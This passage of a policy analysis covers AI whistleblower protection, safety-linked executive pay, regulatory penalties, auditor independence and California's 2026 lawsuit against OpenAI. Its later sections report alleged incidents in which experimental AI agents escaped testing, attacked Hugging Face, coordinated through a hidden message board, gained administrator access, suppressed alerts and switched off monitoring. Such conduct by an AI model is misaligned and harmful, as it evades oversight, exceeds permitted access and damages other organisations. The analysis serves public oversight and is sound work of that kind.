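Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A training method may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a rival could copy it from a few pages of notes. The risk of copying is a strong objection to protecting every disclosure to the public, but a much weaker one to protecting reports to a regulator. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, so Congress would need to amend the act to give AI workers who report such dangers the same immunity.

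A leak could also help someone cause harm. If an employee gave a newspaper the exact wording that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, readers could use it before the developer fixed the flaw. The employee could instead warn the public that the flaw exists and give the wording only to the authorities. A law that protects public disclosure could require this by covering only the details people need to understand the danger.

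Regulators must then secure what they receive. LawAI says that California's law does not require confidentiality when an employee reports to the attorney general. A foreign intelligence service might find it easier to break into a state office than into a frontier developer, and an employee who feared exposure might never report. The state would need secure systems and specialist staff before it could safely receive the most sensitive warnings.

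False alarms are probably the least serious of these problems. An employee may misunderstand a test, or use a safety complaint to protect herself from dismissal for poor work. The reasonable-cause requirement excludes invented complaints, and a company can still dismiss her if it can prove it would have done so without the complaint. A mistaken report normally leads only to an investigation. Evidence from the False Claims Act also suggests that even large rewards need not lead to many worthless cases.

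Rewards based on the present AI penalties would be too small to persuade many people to speak up. Thirty per cent of California's maximum penalty of $1 million is $300,000, less than a sixth of the equity that Kokotajlo was prepared to lose. Legislators could raise the penalties or pay more from public funds, but an employee whose wealth is mostly in company shares would still have a reason to keep quiet.

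## Tying executive pay to safety

A company can tie an executive's pay to safety, but the amount is usually tiny compared with what the executive's shares gain when the company grows. Microsoft is the only leading AI developer known to do this, and it ties pay to cybersecurity, not to the safety of its models. In other industries, badly designed safety bonuses have paid out to executives in a year of disaster and given managers a reason to hide injuries.

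### Five designs

Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer can earn a bonus of $2 million a year. The board could tie her pay to safety in five ways:

1. Safety share: 20% of the bonus depends on a safety score, so a bad year costs her up to $400,000.
2. Cancelling condition: a serious failure, such as hiding an incident from the regulator, costs her the whole bonus, however high the company's profits.
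3. Deferral: the company keeps the bonus for several years and can reduce it if a problem comes to light in the meantime.
4. Conditional shares: she receives shares that become hers (or "vest") only if the company meets certain safety conditions.
5. Clawback: the company recovers money it has already paid her.

Deferral is easier to enforce than clawback because the company still has the money. In 2023 Barclays withheld £17.8 million in deferred pay and bonuses from Jes Staley, its former chief executive, after the British financial regulator found that he had approved a misleading letter to it. If Barclays had already paid him, it might have had to sue him to get the money back.

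A condition that cancels an executive's bonus is powerful but can backfire. If she loses $2 million after any serious incident, she has an incentive to argue that an incident wasn't serious. The condition works better when it punishes concealment, because then reporting the incident protects her bonus.

### A $400,000 bonus against a $10 million gain

Suppose the same executive owns $1 billion in shares and has to decide whether to release a new model now or test it for another month. If releasing it now would raise the share price by 1%, that would add $10 million to her wealth, which is 25 times the safety portion of her bonus and five times the whole bonus.

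An executive who approves an early release might also avoid losing any pay. If the release creates a 10% chance of a serious safety failure that is discovered while the company can still withhold her pay, her expected loss is only a tenth of the amount at stake.

| What she would lose after a failure | Amount | Expected loss | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of one bonus | $400,000 | $40,000 | Release |
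| One whole bonus | $2 million | $200,000 | Release |
| Five years of deferred bonuses | $10 million | $1 million | Release |
| 5% of her shares | $50 million | $5 million | Release |
| 20% of her shares | $200 million | $20 million | Test |

As in the earlier deterrence formula, the executive's expected loss has to exceed her gain. If the chance of forfeiture were 10% and the share price rose 1%, the company would have to put more than 10% of her shares at risk.

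Stopping the executive from selling her shares early also helps. Suppose the share price rises by 1% at the release, then falls to 3% below its starting point once customers discover the model's faults. She makes $10 million if she can sell on the first day, but loses $30 million if she has to hold the shares for three years. However, the share price reflects only the company's own losses, so a ban on selling protects shareholders better than it protects the public.

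### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the main danger of performance pay in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides her effort among several tasks, and her employer can measure the results of some much better than others. If the employer pays for the measurable results, she loses money by spending time on the other tasks, so she neglects them. When the neglected work matters enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed salary.

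A developer might pay its head of safety $5,000 for each known flaw that her team repairs. She earns nothing by looking for unknown flaws, so she moves people from searching to repairing and has them start with the easiest repairs. The team repairs more flaws, but the most dangerous one stays in the model.

A chief executive can also neglect safety in favor of growth, because the stock market measures growth every day and nobody can measure a catastrophe that didn't happen. The obvious remedy is to reward safety more. Holmström and Milgrom's result suggests another, which is to reward growth less, for instance by paying more in salary and less in shares.

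Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found some evidence of this problem in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017). Companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Managers close to the target had apparently cut safety spending or pushed workers harder.

Bonuses for low injury counts have a different weakness, which is that the people who earn them often record the injuries. Walter Cardin was a safety manager for the Shaw Group, a contractor at the Tennessee Valley Authority's nuclear plants. Between 2004 and 2006 he concealed more than 80 injuries, including broken bones and torn ligaments, and the low injury rates helped Shaw collect over $2.5 million in safety bonuses. A judge sentenced him to six and a half years in prison in 2013.

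A bonus can lower the number of reported injuries without making anyone safer, but nobody has a good estimate of how often that happens. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the research on workplace safety incentives in 2012 and found few studies and no firm statistical proof that the incentives suppress injury reports, although several experts believed that some did.

A bonus for having few incidents would be especially risky at an AI developer. Anthropic found its three breaches only by searching old test runs. Under such a bonus, its executives would have lost money by ordering the search.

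### Transocean, Boeing and Microsoft

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The company called 2010 its best year ever for safety in its annual filing the following spring, and it paid its executives much of the safety part of their bonuses. Safety made up a quarter of the bonus formula, and the company measured it by the rate of injuries and incidents and their potential severity.

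The formula could give this result because it averaged the whole company's record. If a company has 300 injuries one year and 250 the next, its rate falls by about 17%, even if 11 of the 250 are deaths in a single explosion. According to press reports at the time, Transocean's board had withheld executives' bonuses for 2009 after four workers died in separate accidents. The directors could have overridden the formula again in 2010. After public criticism, the executives donated their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

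After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, Boeing raised the weight of safety and quality goals to 60% of the annual bonus in its airliner division. The plan in effect when the panel came off had based 75% of the bonus on financial results and 25% on operational goals, which already included safety and quality. Boeing also got a new chief executive that year, and the aviation regulator limited its production, so later improvements can't be credited to the bonus formula alone.

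Microsoft tied executive pay to security after a 2023 attack in which Chinese hackers read the emails of senior American officials. A federal review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the breach. In 2024 the company told Congress that, starting that July, cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual-performance portion of senior executives' bonuses.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already asked for his pay for the year to June 2024 to be cut by about $5 million to acknowledge his responsibility for security. His total pay still rose by 63% to $79.1 million, according to Portfolio's *Túl sokat keresett a Microsoft-vezér, azt kérte, hogy csökkentsék a fizetését* (2024). The cut was about 6% of what he would otherwise have received.

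The following year he earned $96.5 million. *Microsoft-Aktie dreht auf* reports that 70% of his cash bonus depended on financial targets and 30% on his operational performance, which the board rated at 151.67% of target. That combined score doesn't show how he did on security. His $9.5 million payout implies a target bonus of about $7.5 million. If a third of the operational part is based on security, about $750,000 of the target bonus depends on it, which is less than 1% of his total pay that year.

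Microsoft's board also had a lot of growth to reward. Windows Central's *$96.5 million for Nadella* lists achievements from the company's filing, including two more gigawatts of data-centre capacity and 100 million monthly users of its Copilot apps.

Nadella received $90.6 million for the year to June 2026, including a larger cash bonus of $10.3 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*. Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* attributes his failure to earn the full bonus to falling revenue at Xbox, the company's games business. Weak games sales had a more visible effect on his bonus than security did. Executives may have met their security goals, so this is not evidence that the security link failed. But the link normally controls only a small sum, and Nadella's own request in 2024 cost him several times as much.

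### Studies of environmental and social goals

Few researchers have studied pay linked to product safety, but many companies link pay to environmental and social goals, which raise similar problems. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita examined the pay plans of America's 100 largest listed companies in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022). Just over half used such goals. In almost all cases, outsiders could not tell whether the goals gave the chief executive a real incentive or were just an easy way to pay her more. The goals also covered only part of what mattered to workers, customers or the public, so executives could meet them by neglecting the rest.

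Shira Cohen, Igor Kadach and colleagues were more positive in *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (2023). They studied more than 4,000 companies in 21 countries and found that the share tying executive pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals rose from 1% in 2011 to 38% in 2021. Companies that did so later improved on measures such as carbon emissions, but not on financial performance.

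The two studies are compatible, because a goal can improve what it measures and still draw attention from something more important. Selection bias may also explain part of the improvement, because a board that has just approved a plan to cut emissions may then add an emissions target to the chief executive's bonus. The international study is the best evidence that pay goals influence behaviour, but carbon emissions are far easier to measure than the risk that an AI model will escape control.

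### What the law requires of banks and listed companies

| Rule | Who is covered | Deferral | What allows the company to recover pay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK bank pay rules | Senior managers and other staff who take significant risks | At least 40% of larger bonuses, and more for the largest; four years for senior managers | Misconduct, or a serious failure of risk management | In force |
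| US securities Rule 10D-1 | Executives of listed companies | None | Correction of the company's accounts | In force since 2023 |
| Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act | Staff of financial firms with at least $1 billion in assets | 60% for four years for top executives at the largest firms, in the 2016 draft | Misconduct, fraud or misreporting, in the 2016 draft | Never completed |

The British rules come closest to what a safety regulator would want, because a bank can recover a bonus after a failure of risk management even if its accounts were correct. Banks must be able to recover a bonus for at least seven years after awarding it. But in October 2025 the regulators cut the minimum deferral period for senior managers' bonuses from seven years to four, partly to help British banks compete for staff.

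Rule 10D-1 is much narrower. If a listed company has to correct its accounts, it must recover any excess pay that its executives received in the previous three years because of the wrong figures, whether or not the executives were to blame. The theft of a model's weights would not trigger the rule, nor would an attack on a hospital by an AI agent. The rule also covers only pay that depends on financial results or the share price, so it excludes shares that vest just because an executive stays with the company.

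In section 956, Congress gave six agencies nine months in 2010 to ban bank pay that encourages inappropriate risks. They published drafts in 2011 and 2016, and some of them proposed a rule again in 2024 without the Federal Reserve, but none of these drafts became final. A similar order to regulate pay at AI developers could easily go unfinished too, particularly if several agencies had to agree.

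Clawback can also shift the problem to conduct it doesn't cover. In a 2015 study in *The Accounting Review*, Lilian Chan and colleagues found that companies that voluntarily adopted clawback policies used fewer accounting tricks to raise their profits, but did more to raise them through business decisions, such as cutting research. Unlike the accounting tricks, these decisions could not cost executives their bonuses. An AI executive who could lose her shares over a dangerous public release might likewise take more risks with models that only her own staff use.

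### What AI developers pay their leaders for

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 gives an unusually detailed account of pay at a frontier developer. Amodei earns a salary of $1.38 million and received new shares and options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) in 2026. His share awards vest over time, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The awards also had a "performance" condition, but it required only that the company's stock-market registration take effect, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. Anthropic says it pays mostly in shares to keep its leaders and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value.

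Neither account mentions a safety condition. Anthropic has a clawback policy, but it covers corrections to the company's financial statements. The company also bans executives from using financial contracts to hedge against a fall in the price of their shares.

A safety bonus would mean little to someone with Amodei's shareholding. He owns about 240.6 million shares, according to Mint's *IPO*. They were worth about $20 billion at the $83 price that Anthropic (2026) set for its stock-market listing in November. A 1% rise in the price would add $200 million, or 500 times the $400,000 safety bonus in the earlier example.

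Conditions on new shares would have more effect, though still not enough. At the same price, the shares and options that Amodei received in 2026 were worth about $335 million. If Anthropic had made all of them depend on safety, his expected loss would outweigh his gain from a 1% rise in the share price only if he had at least a 60% chance of losing them. He already owns his other shares, so Anthropic could not add conditions to them without his agreement.

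The calculation is very different for an executive who joined later. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options when he joined in 2024 and about $228 million in new awards in 2026, valued in the same way. If he still holds nearly all of these, a 1% rise in the share price would gain him about $14 million. A chance of more than about 6% of losing the 2026 awards would outweigh that gain. Safety-linked shares could therefore strongly influence hired executives but would have little effect on founders, who usually have more say over releases.

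Amodei's interest in the share price may be weaker than his holding suggests. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that each founder has pledged to give 80% of their stock to charity, although the pledges aren't legally binding. If Amodei honors his pledge, he would keep $40 million of a $200 million gain, but he might care just as much about the $160 million for charity. Caution also doesn't always lower the share price. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its training delay.

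According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the founders sold more than 23 million shares in the listing, which would have brought in nearly $2 billion before fees. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that limits on later sales would let many staff and executives sell up to 10% of the restricted shares from the first day of trading and another 35% after the company's 2026 results. These limits expire within months, but a hidden flaw in a model could take longer to appear.

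SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, ties Elon Musk's share awards to growth. One award of a billion shares vests if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and establishes a Mars colony of at least a million people. Another 302.1 million shares, which replaced an earlier xAI award, depend on building data centres in space and reaching a value of $6.6 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX’s IPO Filing*. None of the reported conditions concerns the safety of xAI's models. An AI disaster could delay the awards by reducing SpaceX's market value, but only to the extent that investors expected the company to pay for it.

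Musk also keeps 85.1% of the votes, according to Daily Tribune's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control* (2026), so other shareholders could not outvote him to add a safety condition to his pay.

| Company | What is public about its leaders' pay | Known link to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Salary, and shares and options that mostly vest with time | None |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk's shares depend on market value, a Mars colony and data centres in space | None |
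| Alphabet (Google) | Part of Sundar Pichai's 2022 share award depended on Alphabet's return compared with other large companies | None |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg took a salary of $1 and no bonus or new shares, according to its 2025 filing | None |
| Microsoft | Cash bonus and shares that depend on performance | Cybersecurity, in part of the cash bonus |
| OpenAI | No published pay plan | Unknown |

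In 2022 Alphabet offered several senior executives bonuses of up to $2 million each for progress on social and environmental goals, so it could offer similar bonuses for AI safety. At Meta, a safety bonus would not affect Zuckerberg unless he began accepting bonuses.

OpenAI is not listed, so it doesn't have to publish its executives' pay plans. Its non-profit parent reported paying Sam Altman about $76,000 for 2023, and he told the Senate that year that he had no equity in the company. These disclosures don't show how OpenAI pays the other people who decide on releases. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) says OpenAI may explore a listing as early as 2027, and a prospectus would have to describe its top executives' pay.

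### Overseers without a stake in the profits

A company can also give power over safety to people who don't gain from its growth. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of "financially disinterested trustees". The trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, but its shares carry no right to profits. The trust's chair receives a fixed annual fee, according to Financial Express. This arrangement is close to the fixed salary that Holmström and Milgrom describe, because the trustees lose nothing when a model comes out late.

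The directors they elect do have a small stake in the share price. Under Anthropic's new policy, outside directors receive $100,000 in cash and $325,000 in shares each year, so about three-quarters of their basic pay is in shares. A director who owns a few hundred thousand dollars of stock has much less reason to favour an early release than a founder with $20 billion. Still, Anthropic could easily remove even this incentive by paying directors only in cash.

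The trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, according to NDTV Profit, but the directors it elects could presumably do so, or add safety conditions to future share awards. On most other matters that go to a shareholder vote, the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes through their own company, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as also letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The employees also have a large financial stake. In June 2026, the shares covered by outstanding stock options were worth $98 billion more than the option holders would have to pay for them. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by the end of September, so this averages more than $18 million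 per employee, though former staff hold some of the options.

EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, a summary of an academic paper, criticises arrangements of this kind. Overseers who have nothing to gain may do too little, because founders, investors and staff all press them to put profit first. They may also go too far and defeat their own purpose. For example, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, apparently in part over safety. About 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the board took him back, and several of the researchers most concerned with safety later left.

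OpenAI's non-profit foundation still appoints every director of the business, and its safety committee can block the company's actions on safety and security. These powers are more direct than the Anthropic trust's. But the events of 2023 suggest that a formal veto has little effect if most employees side with the chief executive. Employees who own shares have a financial reason to do so.

### What a safety bonus could measure

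Few boards have put AI goals of any kind into executive pay plans. The pay consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed about 2,500 American companies' 2026 filings and found 58, or 2%, that did, according to EIN Presswire's *AI in Incentive Plans*. Most of these rewarded executives for adopting AI. One industrial company replaced an environmental and social goal with a target for using AI, worth roughly 5% of the bonus. A few plans included managing AI risks, but nearly all the companies reviewed use AI rather than develop it.

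A frontier developer would need goals that suit its own risks. Three possible goals are fairly easy to measure, but executives could game all of them.

| Measure | How executives could game it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports filed late | Take longer to decide that an event is an incident, or search less | Start the count at the first alert, and have outsiders check a random sample of logs |
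| Serious problems found by auditors | Hire a lenient auditor, narrow the audit, or argue that a problem is minor | Let someone outside management choose the auditor and the scope |
| Repairs past their deadline | Set generous deadlines, repair trivial flaws first, or close a case without fixing the cause | Weight flaws by danger and have someone else retest the repairs |

Suppose executives' bonuses depend on the share of discovered incidents that their company reports on time. One developer searches its logs carefully, finds 20 incidents and reports 18 on time, scoring 90%. Another hardly searches, finds five and reports them all on time, scoring 100%, so its executives get the larger bonus. A board could avoid this by also requiring a minimum amount of searching, such as a review of every agent test within a week.

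Weighting flaws by severity would make the repair score harder to manipulate. If a company has 90 trivial flaws and 10 dangerous ones, it can repair 90% of them on time without fixing any of the dangerous ones. If each dangerous flaw counts 20 times as much as a trivial one, the same repairs earn a score of 31%. Executives would then have a reason to argue that dangerous flaws are trivial, so someone who doesn't receive the bonus should rate their severity.

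A formula will always miss something, as Transocean's did, so directors need the power to overrule it after a disaster. They could abuse that power to protect a colleague's bonus. Publishing the formula, the result and the reasons for any change would at least let outsiders judge whether the executive had earned the bonus, which Bebchuk and Tallarita found outsiders could rarely do.

Legislators would struggle to write a good safety formula into law, because the right measures will change as models do. They could more easily require large developers to defer part of their executives' pay and cancel it if those executives hide an incident or knowingly break the company's own safety framework. Such a rule would need no safety score, and an executive who reported bad news promptly would keep the deferred pay. The rule would have little effect on founders unless it also covered shares they already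 own, and they would probably challenge that in court.

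## Penalties, audits and who enforces the rules

The largest fine California can seek for one breach of its frontier AI law equals about 13 minutes of revenue for a developer that earns $40 billion a year. The European Union can fine the same company up to $1.2 billion. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its runaway agents, in the main American case of this kind against a frontier developer. The suit relies on consumer-protection and nuisance laws that are much older than the AI industry. No American law yet requires a developer to hire an outside safety auditor, and the evaluators who already do this work depend on the companies for access.

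### What a breach costs

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes' revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 13 minutes' revenue, then 39 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion, or 11 days' revenue |
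| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $20 million for each day a company defies a shutdown order | 18% of each day's revenue |

Illinois also relies on civil penalties. In California, only the attorney general can sue for them. California legislators cut the maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*. Even the original maximum would have been little more than two hours' revenue for the developer in the table.

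The total fine depends on how a court counts violations. A large developer that failed to report 80 qualifying incidents could owe $80 million, or almost 18 hours' revenue. If a single hidden breach has a 10% chance of being detected, a $1 million fine deters it only if it would earn the company less than $100,000. The fine is a larger share of a smaller company's revenue, but even a developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold takes in $1 million in under 18 hours.

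The EU's fixed amount of €15 million matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of any larger turnover exceeds it. The European Commission can fine a developer for breaking its duties intentionally or through negligence, withholding information, supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model. Actual fines will probably be well below the maximum. The EU's privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, but even Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023 was about 1% of its revenue for the previous year.

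A small fine can still hurt if it comes with a public finding that the company broke its own safety framework. Injured people could cite the finding in their lawsuits, and a bank or hospital might choose another supplier. These effects probably matter more to a large developer than the $1 million, but they follow only if an official brings a case and wins it.

### What an audit checks

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The auditor will check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to asking every new model 500 questions about biological weapons before release. The auditor can confirm that staff asked the questions, kept the answers and got the right manager's approval. The company would still pass the audit if the questions were too easy to reveal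 a dangerous ability.

This kind of audit would still catch a company that skipped the questions because it was in a hurry. It also needs less of the scarce expertise that a full safety test requires, because the auditor does not have to know more about biological weapons than the company does.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors but does not yet require anyone to hire them. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News. Newsom ordered state agencies to bring both laws into effect early.

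The recommendations he released on 18 November would make the audits compulsory and change what they measure. The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. A company that followed its own framework could then still fail if the framework was too weak. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the panel wants the standards to refer to national and international ones, which would mean California didn't have to write them all itself. The state would still have to decide what counts as passing for risks that experts can't yet measure well.

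The panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. An auditor can check the figure against electricity bills and server records. This disclosure would be a useful early sign that a company is handing more of its research to its models, though it would not show what the models are doing.

The European Commission can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask for the source code. If a company says its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, officials can test that claim by asking it for such help thousands of times. SB 53 gives California no comparable power.

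### Who chooses the auditor

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They uncovered a great deal, including the hidden message board the agents had used to coordinate. But OpenAI set the inquiry's limits. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, the extent of its security failures or how well it had investigated and repaired them.

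The investigators were open about these limits, and a restricted report was much better than none. But it left out what OpenAI's managers knew in May and what they did about it. A regulator would most want to know this, and an auditor with a legal mandate could have asked about it.

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies. The pressure comes from the need for access as well as fees, since an evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model.

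Accounting has had the same problem for much longer. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting, so a strict audit could have cost it both fees. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit and created a board to inspect their work. But those companies still choose and pay their auditors.

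The best evidence that this matters comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did.

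The researchers then changed the rules for a random half of the 473 plants in the study. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent someone else to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants began to pollute less.

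The experiment tested these changes together, so the effect of each one is unknown. A smoke reading is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI model. But the result strongly supports taking the choice of auditor away from the company, and suggests rechecking a sample of the auditor's work.

California's panel recommends that the state license auditors and revoke the licence of any that lack independence or technical skill. It also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Licensing alone would leave much of the pressure to please developers in place, because auditors would still want the developers' business. Assignment would remove that pressure, but an assigned auditor may need months to learn how a developer's systems work, and few organisations can do this work at all. The state could ease the difficulty by assigning each auditor for three years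 at a time and then rotating.

The state also benefits financially from the companies it oversees. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the AI industry brought $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Officials who depend on that revenue may hesitate to fail either company, which is a good reason to publish at least a summary of each audit.

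### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. He served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 29 September, according to his office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, in San Francisco Superior Court, he sued the OpenAI Foundation, the company it controls, and up to 100 other defendants whom the state may name later. Reuters described the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

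The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, argues that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed or left out safeguards while training and testing models the company knew to be dangerous, and ran them in a test environment with exploitable flaws. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. Meanwhile, it had assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly monitored such tests.

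The complaint also describes an attack on OpenAI itself, in which swarms of experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the lawsuit's claim that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. OpenAI had reported this itself in early October.

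OpenAI allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that the company counted these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have harmed nobody. Bonta says OpenAI has refused to describe them in detail and has answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

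The first of the lawsuit's two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled people about how safely it tests its models and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. This claim could turn a voluntary promise into something close to a legal duty. The law doesn't require a company to promise constant monitoring, but a company that breaks such a promise may have deceived its customers. Like SB 53, this gives companies some reason to promise less.

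The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. A factory that fills a neighbourhood with smoke is a typical case. The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the tests' social value.

California courts have applied nuisance law to dangerous products before. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was poisonous. They later settled for $305 million. Bonta similarly has to show that OpenAI knew of the danger, which is probably why so much of the complaint is about the company's own warnings. His case is harder in one respect, because most of the harm he fears from OpenAI's agents has not happened, whereas lead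 paint had already poisoned many children.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the company would have to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition, give up any profits from the misconduct and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

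If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties for the two named defendants would total $400,000, or about five minutes of revenue at $40 billion a year. But a court may count violations differently. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million Californian users and counted each user as a violation, the maximum would be $5 billion. The court order is still likely to matter more than the money, because it could dictate how OpenAI tests its next models.

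OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created its framework for disclosing misbehaviour, and that it would continue to work with the attorney general's office. Anthropic, Google and Meta have had similar incidents, so the reply is partly fair, but it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own monitoring, which would be deceptive whatever its competitors did. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

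### Why SB 53 was not enough

California's first major case over a frontier developer's safety does not rest mainly on SB 53, the law the state wrote for such developers. The first page of the complaint names the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53, and neither of the two claims is for the act's own penalties. The state could still use the act indirectly, because a breach of almost any other statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

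The main reason is probably the narrow definition of an incident. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency office said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the act was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Mission Local reported that the act did not cover the other break-ins that came to light over the summer either.

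SB 53's duty to follow a published framework might have offered another basis for enforcement, since the complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. But those policies are not necessarily part of the framework, and the state would have to prove that OpenAI broke a commitment in the framework itself.

An early dispute shows how hard that can be. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model the company treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against a model that deceives or sabotages its developer. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act on its own for long periods, and that its wording had been ambiguous. Companies that write their own rules can apparently benefit from such ambiguity. Fortune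 (2026) reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty under the act is publicly known.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee and wrote AB 1405, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An annual audit would partly answer that question. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which also required yearly outside audits, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an interest in defending his own bill, but Newsom's own panel has now also recommended audits and a broader reporting duty.

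OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

The older laws apply to dangers no legislator foresaw, but they are enforced late and give little guidance beforehand. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. Until then, no developer can know exactly how much monitoring a California court would consider adequate. A specific duty to monitor agents that can reach the internet would have been easier to follow and much easier to enforce.

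### Other investigations and lawsuits

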